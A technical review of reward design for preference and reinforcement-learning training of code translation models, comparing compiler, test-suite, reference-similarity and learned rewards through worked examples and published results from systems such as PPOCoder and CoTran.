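# Reward design for preference optimisation of code translation models

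## Code translation, preference training and the rewards they need

Code translation, or transpilation, converts a program from one programming language into another without changing its behaviour. Companies want it mostly for old software. In *CodePivot*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give the example of COBOL, which many financial systems still depend on but few developers know well. A Java version would be easier to maintain. Other projects translate C programs into safer languages such as Rust, or turn sequential C into CUDA, Nvidia's programming model for running code in parallel on graphics processors. Engineers used to write a separate set of translation rules for each pair of languages, and these rules often failed where the two languages worked differently. A language model instead reads the source program and writes the target program one token (a word or a fragment of one) at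 a time.

A code translation model normally first learns the task by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on source programs paired with finished translations, which it learns to reproduce token by token. The SFT loss only compares tokens, so renaming a variable raises the loss even though the program still works. A wrong comparison operator, which breaks the program, may raise it no more than the renaming does.

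A further stage of training therefore uses the model's own output. The model, called the "policy" in reinforcement learning, generates several candidate translations of one source program. A procedure scores or ranks them, and training makes the higher-rated ones more probable. The score is the reward. It is the only information at this stage about what makes a good translation, so errors in the scoring become errors in the model.

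### Functional equivalence and its stand-ins

*Mutual-Supervised Learning for Sequential-to-Parallel Code Translation* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal as functional equivalence. A translation y is functionally equivalent to a source program x if y(t) = x(t) for every valid input t of x. The definition excludes speed, readability and style. It also makes the source program the only standard of correctness, so if the source has a bug, an equivalent translation has the same bug.

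No algorithm can check this condition for every pair of programs. This follows from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computability theory that no general procedure can decide any non-trivial question about what programs compute. It may still be possible to prove equivalence for a particular pair, but a training run needs to check thousands of new candidates quickly.

In practice, training systems use a test suite, a finite set of inputs with expected outputs. Li and colleagues build this compromise into their definition of the task by counting a translation as valid if it passes the same tests in the suite as the source program. They exclude programs that can give different outputs for the same input, since a test could not check those.

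If a translation gives a wrong output on a share δ of all inputs, the chance that m random tests all miss the fault is (1 − δ)^m, as *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) shows. For a fault that affects 1% of inputs, ten tests miss it 90% of the time, a hundred tests 37%, and five hundred tests less than 1%. The paper argues that a few hundred random tests are enough because most real defects affect a sizeable share of inputs.

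Translation data rarely comes with a few hundred tests. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Code Translation with Syntax-Guided and Semantic-aware Preference Optimization* that two common benchmarks, TransCoder-Test and HumanEval-X, average ten and 6.9 tests per task. Their training dataset, XLCoST, has one example test per program. The formula also assumes random inputs, which a person writing a few quick tests does not supply.

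Researchers usually report two percentages for a translation model. Compilation rate is the share of its translations that the target language's compiler accepts. Pass@1, or computational accuracy, is the share of tasks on which the model's single attempt passes every test. (Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds.) Compilation rate and pass@1 can differ widely. On 233 C-to-CUDA tasks with five tests each, Ke and colleagues measured a compilation rate of 72.10% and a pass@1 of 56.24% for Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 7 billion parameters, so more than a fifth of the translations that compiled were wrong. The much smaller Qwen3-0.6B scored 31.33% and 11.59%, so most of its translations that compiled were wrong. Pass@1 is the better measure, but it still counts a wrong translation as a success if it passes every test (a false pass).

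### Four sources of reward and one small program

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi et al., 2026), a survey of more than fifty papers, sorts rewards into three families: results from tools, similarity to a reference, and scores from a learned evaluator. Compilers and test suites are both tools, but as rewards they fail in different ways, so treating them separately gives four sources to compare.

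Wu and colleagues give an example in which the source program takes an array A and returns its smallest element. The policy produces two C++ translations. The first returns `A[0]`, the first element, which is wrong for most arrays. The second calls `min_element`, the right library function, but contains an error that stops it from compiling. A programmer would discard the first translation and keep the second, because its error is quick to fix.

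**The compiler** checks whether a program is legal in the target language. Its pass-or-fail result is definitive on that question, takes little compute and is the same every time. In this example, it correctly accepts the translation that uses `A[0]` and correctly rejects the one that uses `min_element`, even though the rejected translation is the better one.

**A test suite** runs the candidate and compares its outputs with the expected ones. In the example, the first element is the minimum in every test array, so `A[0]` passes every test and earns the full reward. The `min_element` version never runs and earns zero. Wu and colleagues call this an entanglement of syntax and semantics, in which a single syntax error removes all credit for the logic.

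How likely is such a suite? In an array of five different numbers in random order, the first is the smallest one time in five. Ten random arrays of that kind would all favour `A[0]` about once in ten million suites, but a single test, which is all that XLCoST offers, would do so once in five. A suite of arrays that someone typed in ascending order would never catch the fault, however long it was. Adding the array [3, 1, 2] exposes `A[0]`, and under a pass-or-fail reward both candidates then score zero. The false pass is gone, but the nearly correct program still earns nothing. Partial credit does not rescue it either, because a program that does not compile passes no tests at all, whereas `A[0]` would collect points for every sorted array. (*CodePivot* takes up how much credit to give for passing some tests.)

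**A reference translation** is an existing translation in the training data, and the reward is the candidate's similarity to it. The usual measures are BLEU, which counts the short runs of tokens that two texts share, and CodeBLEU, which also compares the structure of the code. The two candidates' scores therefore depend on how the reference was written. If it calls `min_element`, the broken candidate scores close to the maximum, and it would score just as well if its error were in the logic. If the reference instead finds the minimum with a loop, both candidates differ from it, and even a repaired `min_element` version would earn little reward.

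Näumann, Keidel and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond BLEU* that text similarity reveals little about whether code behaves correctly. They used Meta's LLM Compiler, a model that can turn machine-level code back into a higher-level form, to decompile 1,024 randomly generated programs at each of two optimisation levels. They then recompiled the output, compared it with the original assembly code, and checked whether it still computed the right result. The correlation between similarity and correctness ranged from −0.13 to 0.35, depending on the similarity measure and optimisation level. For unoptimised programs, the average score on BLEU-4, a common variant of BLEU, was 0.77 whether or not the output worked. The exact figures may not carry over to other kinds of code translation, because decompiling is a special case and the output was compared with the original code rather than with someone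 else's translation. The underlying problem still applies, because changing one token can completely alter a program's behaviour, while a full rewrite can preserve it.

**A reward model** is a second model, trained to score candidates. It can give a graded score even to a program that does not compile, and it is the only one of the four that could rank `min_element` above `A[0]` because of the logic. It may not do so, because its score is a prediction that depends on its training examples. CTO, built by Wu and colleagues, relies on a learned comparison of source and translation. *Bootstrapping Niche Multilingual Code Translation via Reinforcement Learning with Execution-Based Verifiable Supervision* (Yuki, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model to predict test results, mainly to avoid running a compiler and test harness for each of 25 languages at every training step. A model trained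 this way would inherit the tests' mistakes. For example, if `A[0]` passed the suite, its training label would be "correct".

Researchers disagree about which source of reward should come first. Masud and colleagues recommend execution as the primary reward for translation wherever someone can test the behaviour. Wu and colleagues argue, in effect, that the available tests are too few to trust. Both can be right, in which case the choice depends largely on how easily one can make more tests.

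### Running the source program

Expected test outputs are easier to obtain for code translation than for writing code from a description. Given only the description "return the smallest element", somebody has to work out that [3, 1, 2] should give 1, and for less trivial programs this is laborious and error-prone. In translation, running the source program gives the expected output for any valid input. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the executable source "a particularly useful oracle", which in software testing means a source of correct answers.

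*BabelCoder* (2025) describes the procedure in a system that repairs translations. A language model reads the source program and proposes test inputs. The system runs both the source and the translation on these inputs and compares their outputs. The inputs come from the source so that a bug in the translation cannot affect the tests meant to reveal it. Li and colleagues build their training data in a similar way. They prompt the model for edge cases, run every source program twice, and drop any program whose outputs differ between runs. They acknowledge that the remaining programs may still be nondeterministic.

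The outputs are then correct by definition, but a person or program still has to choose the inputs. If a language model proposes only sorted arrays, the tests will not detect the `A[0]` error.

Some inputs also lie outside what the source program was meant to handle. An empty array has no minimum, for example, so two correct programs that find the minimum may well handle it differently. Ke and colleagues point out that a difference in outputs doesn't by itself show whether the translation is wrong or the test is invalid, and their system discards such cases.

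The source code must also run, and code from public repositories often does not because it calls missing libraries or functions. Ke and colleagues started with 501,732 C functions and kept the 14,687 that compiled, about 3%.

### Preference pairs: the DPO loss

A reward has to change the model's parameters before it has any effect, and one way to arrange that is to use only the ranking. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the training data consist of pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected translation of the same source program. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived this loss for a single pair:

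loss = −log σ( β · log( π(w | x) / π₀(w | x) ) − β · log( π(l | x) / π₀(l | x) ) )

- x is the source program, w the preferred translation and l the rejected one (for "win" and "lose").
- π(w | x) is the probability that the policy, given x, writes exactly w.
- π₀(w | x) is the same probability under a frozen copy of the model, usually as it stood after SFT. The literature calls this copy the reference model. It has nothing to do with a reference translation.
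- The logarithm of the ratio is positive if the policy has become more likely to write the translation than the frozen copy is, and negative if it has become less likely.
- β is a positive constant that sets how strongly training holds the policy to the frozen copy. With a small β, the policy has to move further from the copy to reach the same loss.
- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Its result here is the probability, according to the policy, that w beats l.
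- The minus sign and the outer logarithm make the loss small when that probability is close to 1.

At the start, the policy and the frozen copy are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose that after some training the log-ratio is +2 for the preferred translation and −3 for the rejected one, with β at 0.1. The difference inside σ is then 0.5, the probability is 0.62 and the loss falls to 0.47. The pair's weight in the gradient also falls, from 0.5 to 0.38 (both times β), so training concentrates on the pairs the policy still ranks wrongly.

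The formula comes from an older objective, which is to maximise the expected reward minus β times a measure of how far the policy has drifted from the frozen copy. The best policy for a reward r gives each translation a probability proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β). Solving for r gives β · log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the source program. This term cancels when the rewards of two translations of the same program are subtracted, leaving the expression inside σ. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore drop the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning loop that earlier methods needed.

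The loss has no term for what the programs do. If the compiler decides which translation wins, then `A[0]` is the preferred translation w and `min_element` is the rejected translation l, and training makes the policy more likely to write code that returns the first element. The loss also ignores the size of the difference, so it treats a pair with one perfect and one hopeless translation the same way as a near tie.

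### Groups of candidates: the GRPO advantage

Online reinforcement learning uses the reward as a number. The policy writes new candidates throughout training, and each receives a score as it appears. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems, draws a group of candidates for the same prompt and compares each with the rest of its group:

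advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If one of eight translations of a program passes the tests (reward 1) and seven fail (reward 0), the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The passing candidate gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the others about −0.38. (Software that divides by seven instead of eight when computing the standard deviation gets +2.47 and −0.35.) Every token of a candidate receives that candidate's advantage. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) explains that training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others, but stops pushing ("clips") once a token's probability has moved beyond a narrow band, typically about 20% from where it started.

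Because candidates are compared only with others for the same prompt, they are not penalised for attempting a hard program. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives rare outcomes more weight, whereas with four passes out of eight, the advantages are only +1 and −1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes this as a bias towards questions on which the candidates' rewards hardly differ. Some researchers leave out the division, but the model then learns less from a single success among many failures.

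The array example also gives a bad result here. Suppose seven of the eight candidates return `A[0]` and the eighth calls `min_element` but has the compile error. If the test suite contains only sorted arrays, the seven get +0.38 each and the eighth gets −2.65, so training strongly discourages the only candidate with sound logic.

If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. The same happens when all eight pass. (The standard deviation is also zero in these cases, so implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) avoids this by giving every pass +1 and every failure −1, regardless of the other results in the group. Most remedies, though, start with a reward that can take more than two values.

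The loss of signal is common. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports it in 28–45% of training batches for models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters trained on mathematics problems. Across 245 runs, its frequency early in training accounted for 62% of the variance in final accuracy. Verma describes a run on a task too hard for the model, in which the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps.

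Those experiments did not involve translation, but translation into a less common language produces the same conditions, because a single compile error results in a zero. Li and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder on translation into Haskell from eight other languages, and its pass@1 was 0.00% from each. With a pass-or-fail reward, almost every group from that model would contain only zeros, which is a practical reason to run SFT first. After SFT on about 2,000 verified translations per target language, the model's pass@1 into Haskell was between 21% and 36%, which is enough for many groups to contain both successes and failures.

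Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the older method from which GRPO takes its clipped update. During training, PPO also trains a second network, about as large as the policy, to predict the reward, and compares each candidate's reward with that prediction.

### Where each method meets the reward

Among the translation systems that later sections describe, CTO trains on preference pairs with a variant of DPO. PPOCoder and CoTran use PPO, while CodePivot and NicheCodeTranslator (Yuki and colleagues) use GRPO. OORL combines an online algorithm with a preference method.

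The choice between offline and online training affects when a bad reward does its damage. Standard DPO is offline, so the SFT model generates the pairs and the reward labels them once. A wrong label stays in the data, but training adds no new pairs with the same error, and a person can inspect the pairs before training starts. Online training draws new samples from the current policy. *DeepSeekMath* reports that on mathematics problems, a simple method (keep the correct answers and train on them) did about equally well with fresh and old samples early on, and clearly better with fresh samples later. But an online reward also has to judge programs that its designers had not seen. For example, if the policy writes `A[0]` even once when the test suite contains only sorted arrays and other candidates in the group fail to compile, the update makes `A[0]` more likely in the next group.

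## PPOCoder: scoring a translation against a fixed reference

PPOCoder is an early system that rewards a candidate partly for its similarity to the reference translation. Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied PPO to CodeT5, a small open code model that they had first fine-tuned on translation pairs from XLCoST. The policy writes ten or more candidates for each source program, and each candidate earns

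reward = execution signal + syntax match + data-flow match − β · drift

The execution signal is +1 if the candidate passes every unit test, −0.3 if it fails any of them, −0.6 if it crashes and −1 if it does not compile. Where a dataset has no tests, the signal is +1 if the program compiles and −1 if it doesn't. PPOCoder's translation training used this compile-only signal because Shojaee and colleagues treated XLCoST as a dataset without unit tests, so no translated program was run during training.

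The drift term is the log-ratio from the DPO loss, log(π/π₀), applied at each token. PPOCoder uses β = 0.01 for translation, so a 100-token program loses about 0.7 of reward if every token is twice as likely under π as under π₀. The other three terms are added only at the last token.

### Syntax trees and data flow

Suppose the source program is again the one that returns the smallest element of an array A, and the reference translation is this Python function:

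```python
def smallest(A):
    m = A[0]
    for x in A:
        if x < m:
            m = x
    return m
```

A syntax tree shows how the parts of a program nest inside one another. In simplified form, with the matching code on the right, the tree for this function is:

```
function
├── parameter list       (A)
├── assignment           m = A[0]
│   └── list item        A[0]
├── for loop
│   └── if
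│       ├── comparison   x < m
│       └── assignment   m = x
└── return               return m
```

Each node and everything below it form a sub-tree, so this tree has nine sub-trees. The syntax match is the share of the reference's sub-trees that also occur in the candidate. The comparison ignores the leaves, which hold names and symbols, so renaming a variable doesn't change the syntax match. Operators such as `<` are also leaves in tree-sitter, the parser that PPOCoder uses.

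A data-flow graph records where each variable gets its value. Here m gets its first value from A, x gets its values from A, and m may later get a value from x, which makes three edges. The data-flow match is the share of these edges that the candidate also has, after all variable names are replaced with numbered ones. The comparison `x < m` decides whether an assignment happens, but it adds no edge because it passes no value to any variable.

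The table shows scores for three candidates that all compile. It leaves out the drift term, and the last column assumes a test suite that catches both wrong programs.

| Candidate | Correct? | Syntax match | Data-flow match | Reward from compiler and reference | Reward from tests and reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reference with `>` instead of `<` | No (returns the largest element) | 9/9 | 3/3 | 3.00 | 1.70 |
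| `return min(A)` | Yes | 1/9 | 0/3 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| `return A[0]` | No | 2/9 | 0/3 | 1.22 | −0.08 |

The program with the wrong operator gets the maximum reward. The correct one-line version ranks last under the compiler-only reward, below even `A[0]`, which happens to share the expression `A[0]` with the reference. Real tools add layers to the tree and count repeated uses of a variable as extra edges, which changes the fractions, but the near-copy still ranks first.

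Good tests do not fully fix this. Passing instead of failing is worth 1.3 points, but the two matches together are worth up to 2, so a program that fails can still outscore one that passes if it resembles the reference much more closely. Without tests, a program that does not compile earns at most 1 point and one that compiles earns at least 1, so programs that compile never score below those that don't. Among programs that compile, only resemblance to the reference affects the score.

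### CodeBLEU: the same comparison as a metric

PPOCoder took both matches from an evaluation metric. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, wanted a replacement for BLEU, which comes from the translation of human languages. Their metric is a weighted average:

CodeBLEU = 0.25 · BLEU + 0.25 · weighted BLEU + 0.25 · syntax match + 0.25 · data-flow match

Weighted BLEU counts single tokens and gives keywords such as `int` or `return` five times the weight of other tokens. After trying several settings, Ren and colleagues recommended weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, so most of the score depends on structure.

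One of their examples shows why they added data flow. A function should compute a mean and return y, but the candidate returns x. BLEU gives it 95.47 out of 100 and the syntax match gives it 100, but the data-flow match detects that the returned value comes from the wrong variable. In another example, a correct candidate differs from the reference only in a variable name, and it scores 75.71 under BLEU and 88.04 under CodeBLEU. Apart from these differences, both candidates copy the reference. Neither example includes a correct program that uses a different algorithm, such as `min(A)`.

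The evidence that CodeBLEU tracks quality is also weaker than it looks. For Java-to-C# translation, Ren and colleagues report a correlation of 0.970 with programmers' ratings, against 0.940 for BLEU. Each correlation is based on only four pairs of averages, one for each of three models and one for human translators. Counting exact matches with the reference did almost as well, at 0.968. A metric can correctly rank four systems of very different quality and still be poor at ranking two translations of the same program, which a reward must do.

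### What PPOCoder achieved in 2023

On XLCoST's test programs, reinforcement learning raised average compilation rates by 6 to 22 percentage points, depending on the language. From Java to Python, the rate rose from 60.61% to 92.14%. Average CodeBLEU rose or fell by less than one point. Shojaee and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy had not simply learned to write short, trivial programs that compile. The small change also means that the translations became hardly more similar to the references, although the reward included half of CodeBLEU's components.

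Shojaee and colleagues tested correctness on the TransCoder benchmark, which has unit tests. About 30% of its functions also appear in XLCoST, because both datasets draw on the programming website GeeksforGeeks. The researchers removed this overlap before testing. Average accuracy over six directions between C++, Java and Python rose from 31.9% to 56.3%. Compile errors fell from 43.2% to 13.3%, while crashes, wrong outputs and time-outs together rose from about 25% to 30%. The gain thus came from programs that had previously failed to compile, most of which now worked. In translation from Python to C++, accuracy improved from 26.1% to 39.0%, but the share of translations with wrong outputs doubled, from 11.1% to 23.2%.

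Which terms of the reward did the work? Shojaee and colleagues trained versions of the Java-to-Python model with different terms and measured how often the output compiled:

| Reference terms in the reward | Without the compiler signal | With the compiler signal |
|---|---|---|
| Data-flow match | 67.4% | 73.2% |
| Syntax match | 80.1% | 87.4% |
| Both | 87.9% | 92.1% |

Every version kept the drift penalty. The compiler signal alone helped only slightly, which Shojaee and colleagues attribute to its sparsity. Most of the gain in legal Python came from rewarding resemblance to the references, probably because they had kept only references that compile. But a compilation rate cannot show whether the two matches also made translations more correct.

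Another experiment in the paper did measure correctness, on writing Python from short descriptions. The training data for that task had tests, so the execution signal used its full scale. Pass@1 was 3.4% before reinforcement learning and 16.4% with the execution signal alone. It rose to 18.3% with the syntax match added, 21.2% with the data-flow match added instead, and 26.1% with both. The syntax match improved compilation more, while the data-flow match improved correctness more, as their definitions suggest. This is better evidence for reference terms than the translation experiments provide, though it concerns a weak model and a different task.

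### The 2026 re-run

Wu and colleagues used PPOCoder as a baseline for CTO. They report that they took its reward function and settings from the 2023 paper and applied PPO to their own fine-tuned CodeT5, which had 770 million parameters. Accuracy fell in eleven of twelve comparisons:

| Direction | TransCoder-Test: SFT | TransCoder-Test: PPOCoder | HumanEval-X: SFT | HumanEval-X: PPOCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
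| C++ to Java | 73.65 | 72.20 | 47.56 | 42.68 |
| C++ to Python | 70.91 | 57.11 | 43.90 | 40.85 |
| Java to C++ | 80.73 | 65.74 | 45.73 | 42.68 |
| Java to Python | 72.41 | 52.15 | 65.24 | 59.76 |
| Python to C++ | 65.95 | 38.97 | 27.44 | 26.83 |
| Python to Java | 66.39 | 51.24 | 28.66 | 29.27 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the reward does not always help and may even destabilise a fine-tuned model. The drop from 65.95% to 38.97% for Python to C++ is probably not evidence of this, because their PPOCoder figures seem to come from an earlier paper rather than a new run. All six figures on TransCoder-Test lie within 0.15 points of those that Shojaee and colleagues published in 2023 (72.1, 57.1, 65.6, 52.1, 39.0 and 51.1), and a new run from a much stronger model would be very unlikely to land so close six times. The 2023 figures also come from a test set that excludes functions overlapping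 with XLCoST, whereas the task counts that Wu and colleagues give match the full set.

If the table includes the 2023 results or the 2023 model, the large falls come from comparing results with two different starting points. The 2023 CodeT5 model scored 26.1% from Python to C++ before reinforcement learning, so 39.0% was an improvement for that model.

The HumanEval-X results have no such counterpart in the 2023 paper and are safer to use. Scores fell in five translation directions and rose in one. Each direction has 164 tasks, so the largest fall, in Java-to-Python translation, is nine tasks, and the changes in Python-to-C++ and Python-to-Java are one task each. This suggests that the reward did mild harm or nothing to a model that could already write legal code. That fits the 2023 pattern, in which the improvement came from repairing compile errors, since a better starting model has fewer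 of them to repair.

These results do not show that the reference terms caused even the small falls in accuracy. They come from one re-implementation, by researchers with a competing method, that changed the reward and the algorithm together. Poorly chosen PPO settings could lower accuracy with any reward. A fair test would run the same algorithm from the same fine-tuned model, with and without the two matches in the reward, and measure accuracy on tests.

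Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) came close to such a test in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, though for writing Python from descriptions. They trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO, using one type of reward at a time. Their similarity reward combined token overlap (30%) with syntax tree structure (70%). On difficult training problems, it lowered Qwen2.5-Coder's score on the HumanEval benchmark from 88.4% to 86.6% but raised its score on the MBPP benchmark from 82.5% to 83.9%. Rewarding the share of tests passed gave 91.5% and 85.2%. On easy training problems, the similarity reward did slightly better than the test reward on HumanEval, at 90.9% against 90.2%. Neither of the two models that write code from left to right, as most language models do, came close to collapsing, but the similarity reward did not reliably improve performance,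 especially on difficult problems.

### The case for references

A reference-based reward needs no test inputs, sandbox or working program, so it can score code that calls missing libraries. Ren and colleagues similarly argued for CodeBLEU on the grounds that running code requires a separate compiler and set-up for each language. Ouyang and colleagues found that running tests roughly doubled training time for the two left-to-right models, whereas comparing with a reference took about as long as a simple syntax check.

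The score is also graded, so a GRPO group in which every candidate fails can still have nonzero advantages. The differences in score may have nothing to do with correctness, so training on such a group can push the policy to imitate the reference when it would otherwise have learned nothing.

Parallel corpora supply the references, but they have far more for some language pairs than for others. XLCoST has 8,991 training pairs of Java and Python programs, and Shojaee and colleagues kept the 4,811 in which both programs compiled. They had only 92 pairs for PHP and C. Wu and colleagues add that treating one translation as the full meaning of the source program restricts the variety of the output and passes on any errors in the reference.

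The strongest recent evidence for keeping references comes from *AutoDecompiler* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which combines them with tests to train models that turn assembly code back into C. It reuses PPOCoder's execution scale of +1, −0.3, −0.6 and −1 and its syntax and data-flow matches, but weights execution at 1.0, syntax at 0.3 and data flow at 0.2. It also gives a weight of 0.5 to a check that the output is C-like code. The two matches can now add at most 0.5, which is less than the 1.3 points between passing and failing. `min(A)` would earn 1.53 and the near-copy with the wrong operator 0.70, provided that the tests catch the error.

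In Liu and colleagues' experiments with a model of 1.3 billion parameters, 73.19% of outputs passed all tests with the full reward, compared with 65.12% without the syntax match, 61.80% without the execution signal and 60.78% without the data-flow match. Removing the execution signal therefore lowered the pass rate slightly less than removing the data-flow match. This result may not hold generally, because they chose the weights using the same model and benchmark, which favours the full combination over any version with a part missing. The model also received compiler errors and failed tests as text between attempts, so it still learned from execution without the execution reward. And in decompilation the reference is the original program, which a correct output is more likely to resemble than a correct translation is to resemble one particular programmer's version.

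## CoTran: tests generated from the source program

PPOCoder's translation data had no tests, so its reward never depended on running a translation. Software can generate the missing tests from the source program. *Leveraging Automated Unit Tests for Unsupervised Code Translation* (Rozière, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used tests generated this way to select training data for TransCoder-ST. Two years later, CoTran used the test results as a reward.

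### TransCoder-ST: tests as a filter

Rozière and colleagues started with 333,542 Java functions that compiled on their own. They ran EvoSuite, an open-source test generator for Java, on each function for 20 seconds. EvoSuite repeatedly alters and recombines test inputs, keeping the ones that run more of the function's code.

Some of the resulting suites checked only a small part of what a function does, so the researchers used mutation testing to find the thorough ones. A tool makes copies of the function, called mutants, each with one small fault, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. The suite's mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test. The researchers kept a suite only if it scored above 90% and had at least two assertions, which left 103,488 functions, or 31%. A suite of sorted arrays for the smallest-element function would get a lower score, because a mutant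 that always returns `A[0]` would pass every test.

Scripts then converted the tests to Python and C++. An existing model wrote 20 translations of each function, and the first one that passed the whole suite became a training example for SFT. The best version, which created new examples throughout training, averaged 66.3% pass@1 over the six directions between C++, Java and Python, compared with 53.7% for the best earlier models. Dropping the 90% threshold from a simpler version lowered the average from 60.1% to 58.7%. Python-to-Java translation lost 5.6 points, while both directions into C++ improved slightly.

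Generated tests can also enforce unwanted behaviour. A Java factorial function that uses long integers returns a negative number for 21, because the true result is too large for the type. Python integers have no such limit, so the natural Python translation gives the right answer and fails the test. A translation passes only if it imitates Java's fixed-size integers. Rozière and colleagues found that a fourth round of one version produced more training examples but lowered accuracy from 63.1% to 59.4%, which they attribute to translations of this kind.

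### Symbolic execution

*CoTran* (Jana, Jha and colleagues, 2023) generates tests by symbolic execution instead of EvoSuite's search. A symbolic execution tool works through a program with symbols in place of actual values. At each branch it records the condition for going either way, and a constraint solver looks for inputs that satisfy all the conditions along a path.

Take a Java version of the function that returns the smallest element:

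```java
static int smallest(int[] A) {
    int m = A[0];
    for (int x : A)
        if (x < m) m = x;
    return m;
}
```

For an array with two elements a and b, the execution path depends only on whether b < a. The solver might choose [7, 5] for the path where this is true and [5, 7] for the path where it is false. The function returns 5 for both arrays. A translation that returns `A[0]` gives 7 for the first array and fails. The tool produces this unsorted array because the source program compares the two elements.

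The number of paths grows quickly with branches and loops, so tools have to stop somewhere. CoTran uses Symflower, a commercial tool that aims to cover all linearly independent paths through a function. (In such a set, each path adds at least one step that the earlier ones did not take.)

Covering every path still leaves most input values untested. A Java function that returns `x / 2` for an integer x has a single path, so one test covers it. If the solver generates 4 as the input, a Python translation with the same `/` passes, although Python would return 3.5 for 7 where Java returns 3. TransCoder, the model that Rozière and colleagues started from, made this mistake.

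### How CoTran computes the reward

CoTran trains two copies of CodeT5, each with about 220 million parameters. One translates Java to Python and the other Python to Java. After separate SFT, the two train together:

1. The first model translates a Java program into Python.
2. The second model translates that Python back into Java.
3. A checker looks for errors in each output. For Java this is the compiler. Python has no separate compilation step, so CoTran uses pylint, a program that analyses Python code without running it.
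4. The tests that Symflower generated from the original Java program run on the new Java program.
5. PPO updates both models.

CoTran alternates PPO with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In each round, it trains one version of the model pair with each method and keeps the version that passes more of the generated tests on validation programs.

The reward has two main parts:

compiler feedback = c · exp( −½ · ( (n − r) / (r/4) )² )

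test feedback = (tests passed + ε) / (number of tests + ε)

- c is 2 if the program compiles. Otherwise it is the position of the first error, counted in tokens, divided by n + 1.
- n is the length of the model's output in tokens.
- r is the length of the reference. For the Python output, this is the Python program in the training pair. For the new Java program, it is the original Java program.
- ε is a small positive number.

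Each model receives the compiler feedback for its own output plus the shared test feedback, minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point.

A program that doesn't compile earns between 0 and 1 before the length adjustment, depending on how far the checker gets. This separates candidates that PPOCoder's pass-or-fail compiler signal would score the same. But the position of an error is a crude measure of how bad it is, since a program with a typing mistake in the first line earns almost nothing even if the rest is perfect.

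The table applies the formulas to Python translations of `smallest`. The reference is the loop version from the previous section, which has 27 tokens, not counting line breaks and indentation. The two tests are [7, 5] and [5, 7]. The scores leave out the drift penalty and assume that the second model translates faithfully, except that it treats a missing colon as if it were there.

| Python translation | Correct? | c | Length factor | Compiler feedback | Test feedback | Total |
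|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reference itself | Yes | 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| The reference with `>` instead of `<` | No | 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| The reference without the colon after `if x < m` | No (does not run) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.81 |
| `return min(A)` | Yes | 2 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| `return A[0]` | No | 2 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| `print("Hello")` | No | 2 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

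### The length guard

The length factor is meant to prevent gaming. Without it, a program that only prints "Hello" would earn the full 2 points from the compiler, whatever the source program does. Jana and colleagues multiply the compiler feedback by a bell curve that peaks when the output is as long as the reference and has a standard deviation of a quarter of that length. An output 10% shorter or longer than the reference loses 8% of its compiler feedback, and one 50% shorter or longer loses 86%.

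CodeBERT, an older model that Jana and colleagues fine-tuned on the same data, was an extreme example of a model whose code compiles but does not work. Its Java compiled 96.79% of the time, the highest rate of any system they tested, but only 0.74% of its translations were correct.

The guard makes the reward depend on a reference again, though only on its length. In the table, the correct one-line translation scores lower than the loop with the wrong operator and even the program that does not run. The short function exaggerates the problem. CoTran's training data contains whole programs, in which most translations need similar code for input and output, so their lengths should differ less. Even so, the reward penalises replacing a loop with a library call, as Python programmers often do, unless the reference does the same.

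The guard also can't detect a useless program of the right length. Detecting one depends on the test feedback, but Symflower produced tests for only 5,738 Java programs in a training set of 55,179 pairs, with an average of 6.34 tests each. If a program has no tests, the formula gives ε/ε = 1 for any output. For any such pairs in the reinforcement learning stage, only the compiler, the guard and the drift penalty would have distinguished good translations from bad ones.

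### What the round trip can prove

The tests run on the Java program that the second model wrote, not on the Python translation. Jana and colleagues did this so that they could use the original Java tests without converting them to another language. As a result, the score for the Python translation also depends on the second model, which makes its own mistakes.

Suppose the first model writes `>` instead of `<`. Because the function is called `smallest`, the second model may replace the odd comparison with the usual `<`. The new Java program then passes every test, and the faulty Python translation earns 3.00 instead of 2.00.

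Language models do repair code in this way. Vallecillos Ruiz, Grishina and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Latent Automated Program Repair Capabilities of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 translate faulty Java functions into English and back into Java, without asking it to fix anything. For 100 of 164 faulty functions, it produced at least one version that passed all the tests, and the researchers judged 97 of these repairs correct. They suggest that models tend to produce common code patterns, which are usually free of bugs. CoTran's training may strengthen this tendency. In the supervised rounds, the second model receives the first model's Python, errors included, and learns to reproduce the original Java program. In the PPO rounds, it receives a higher reward if the tests pass, regardless of the quality of the Python.

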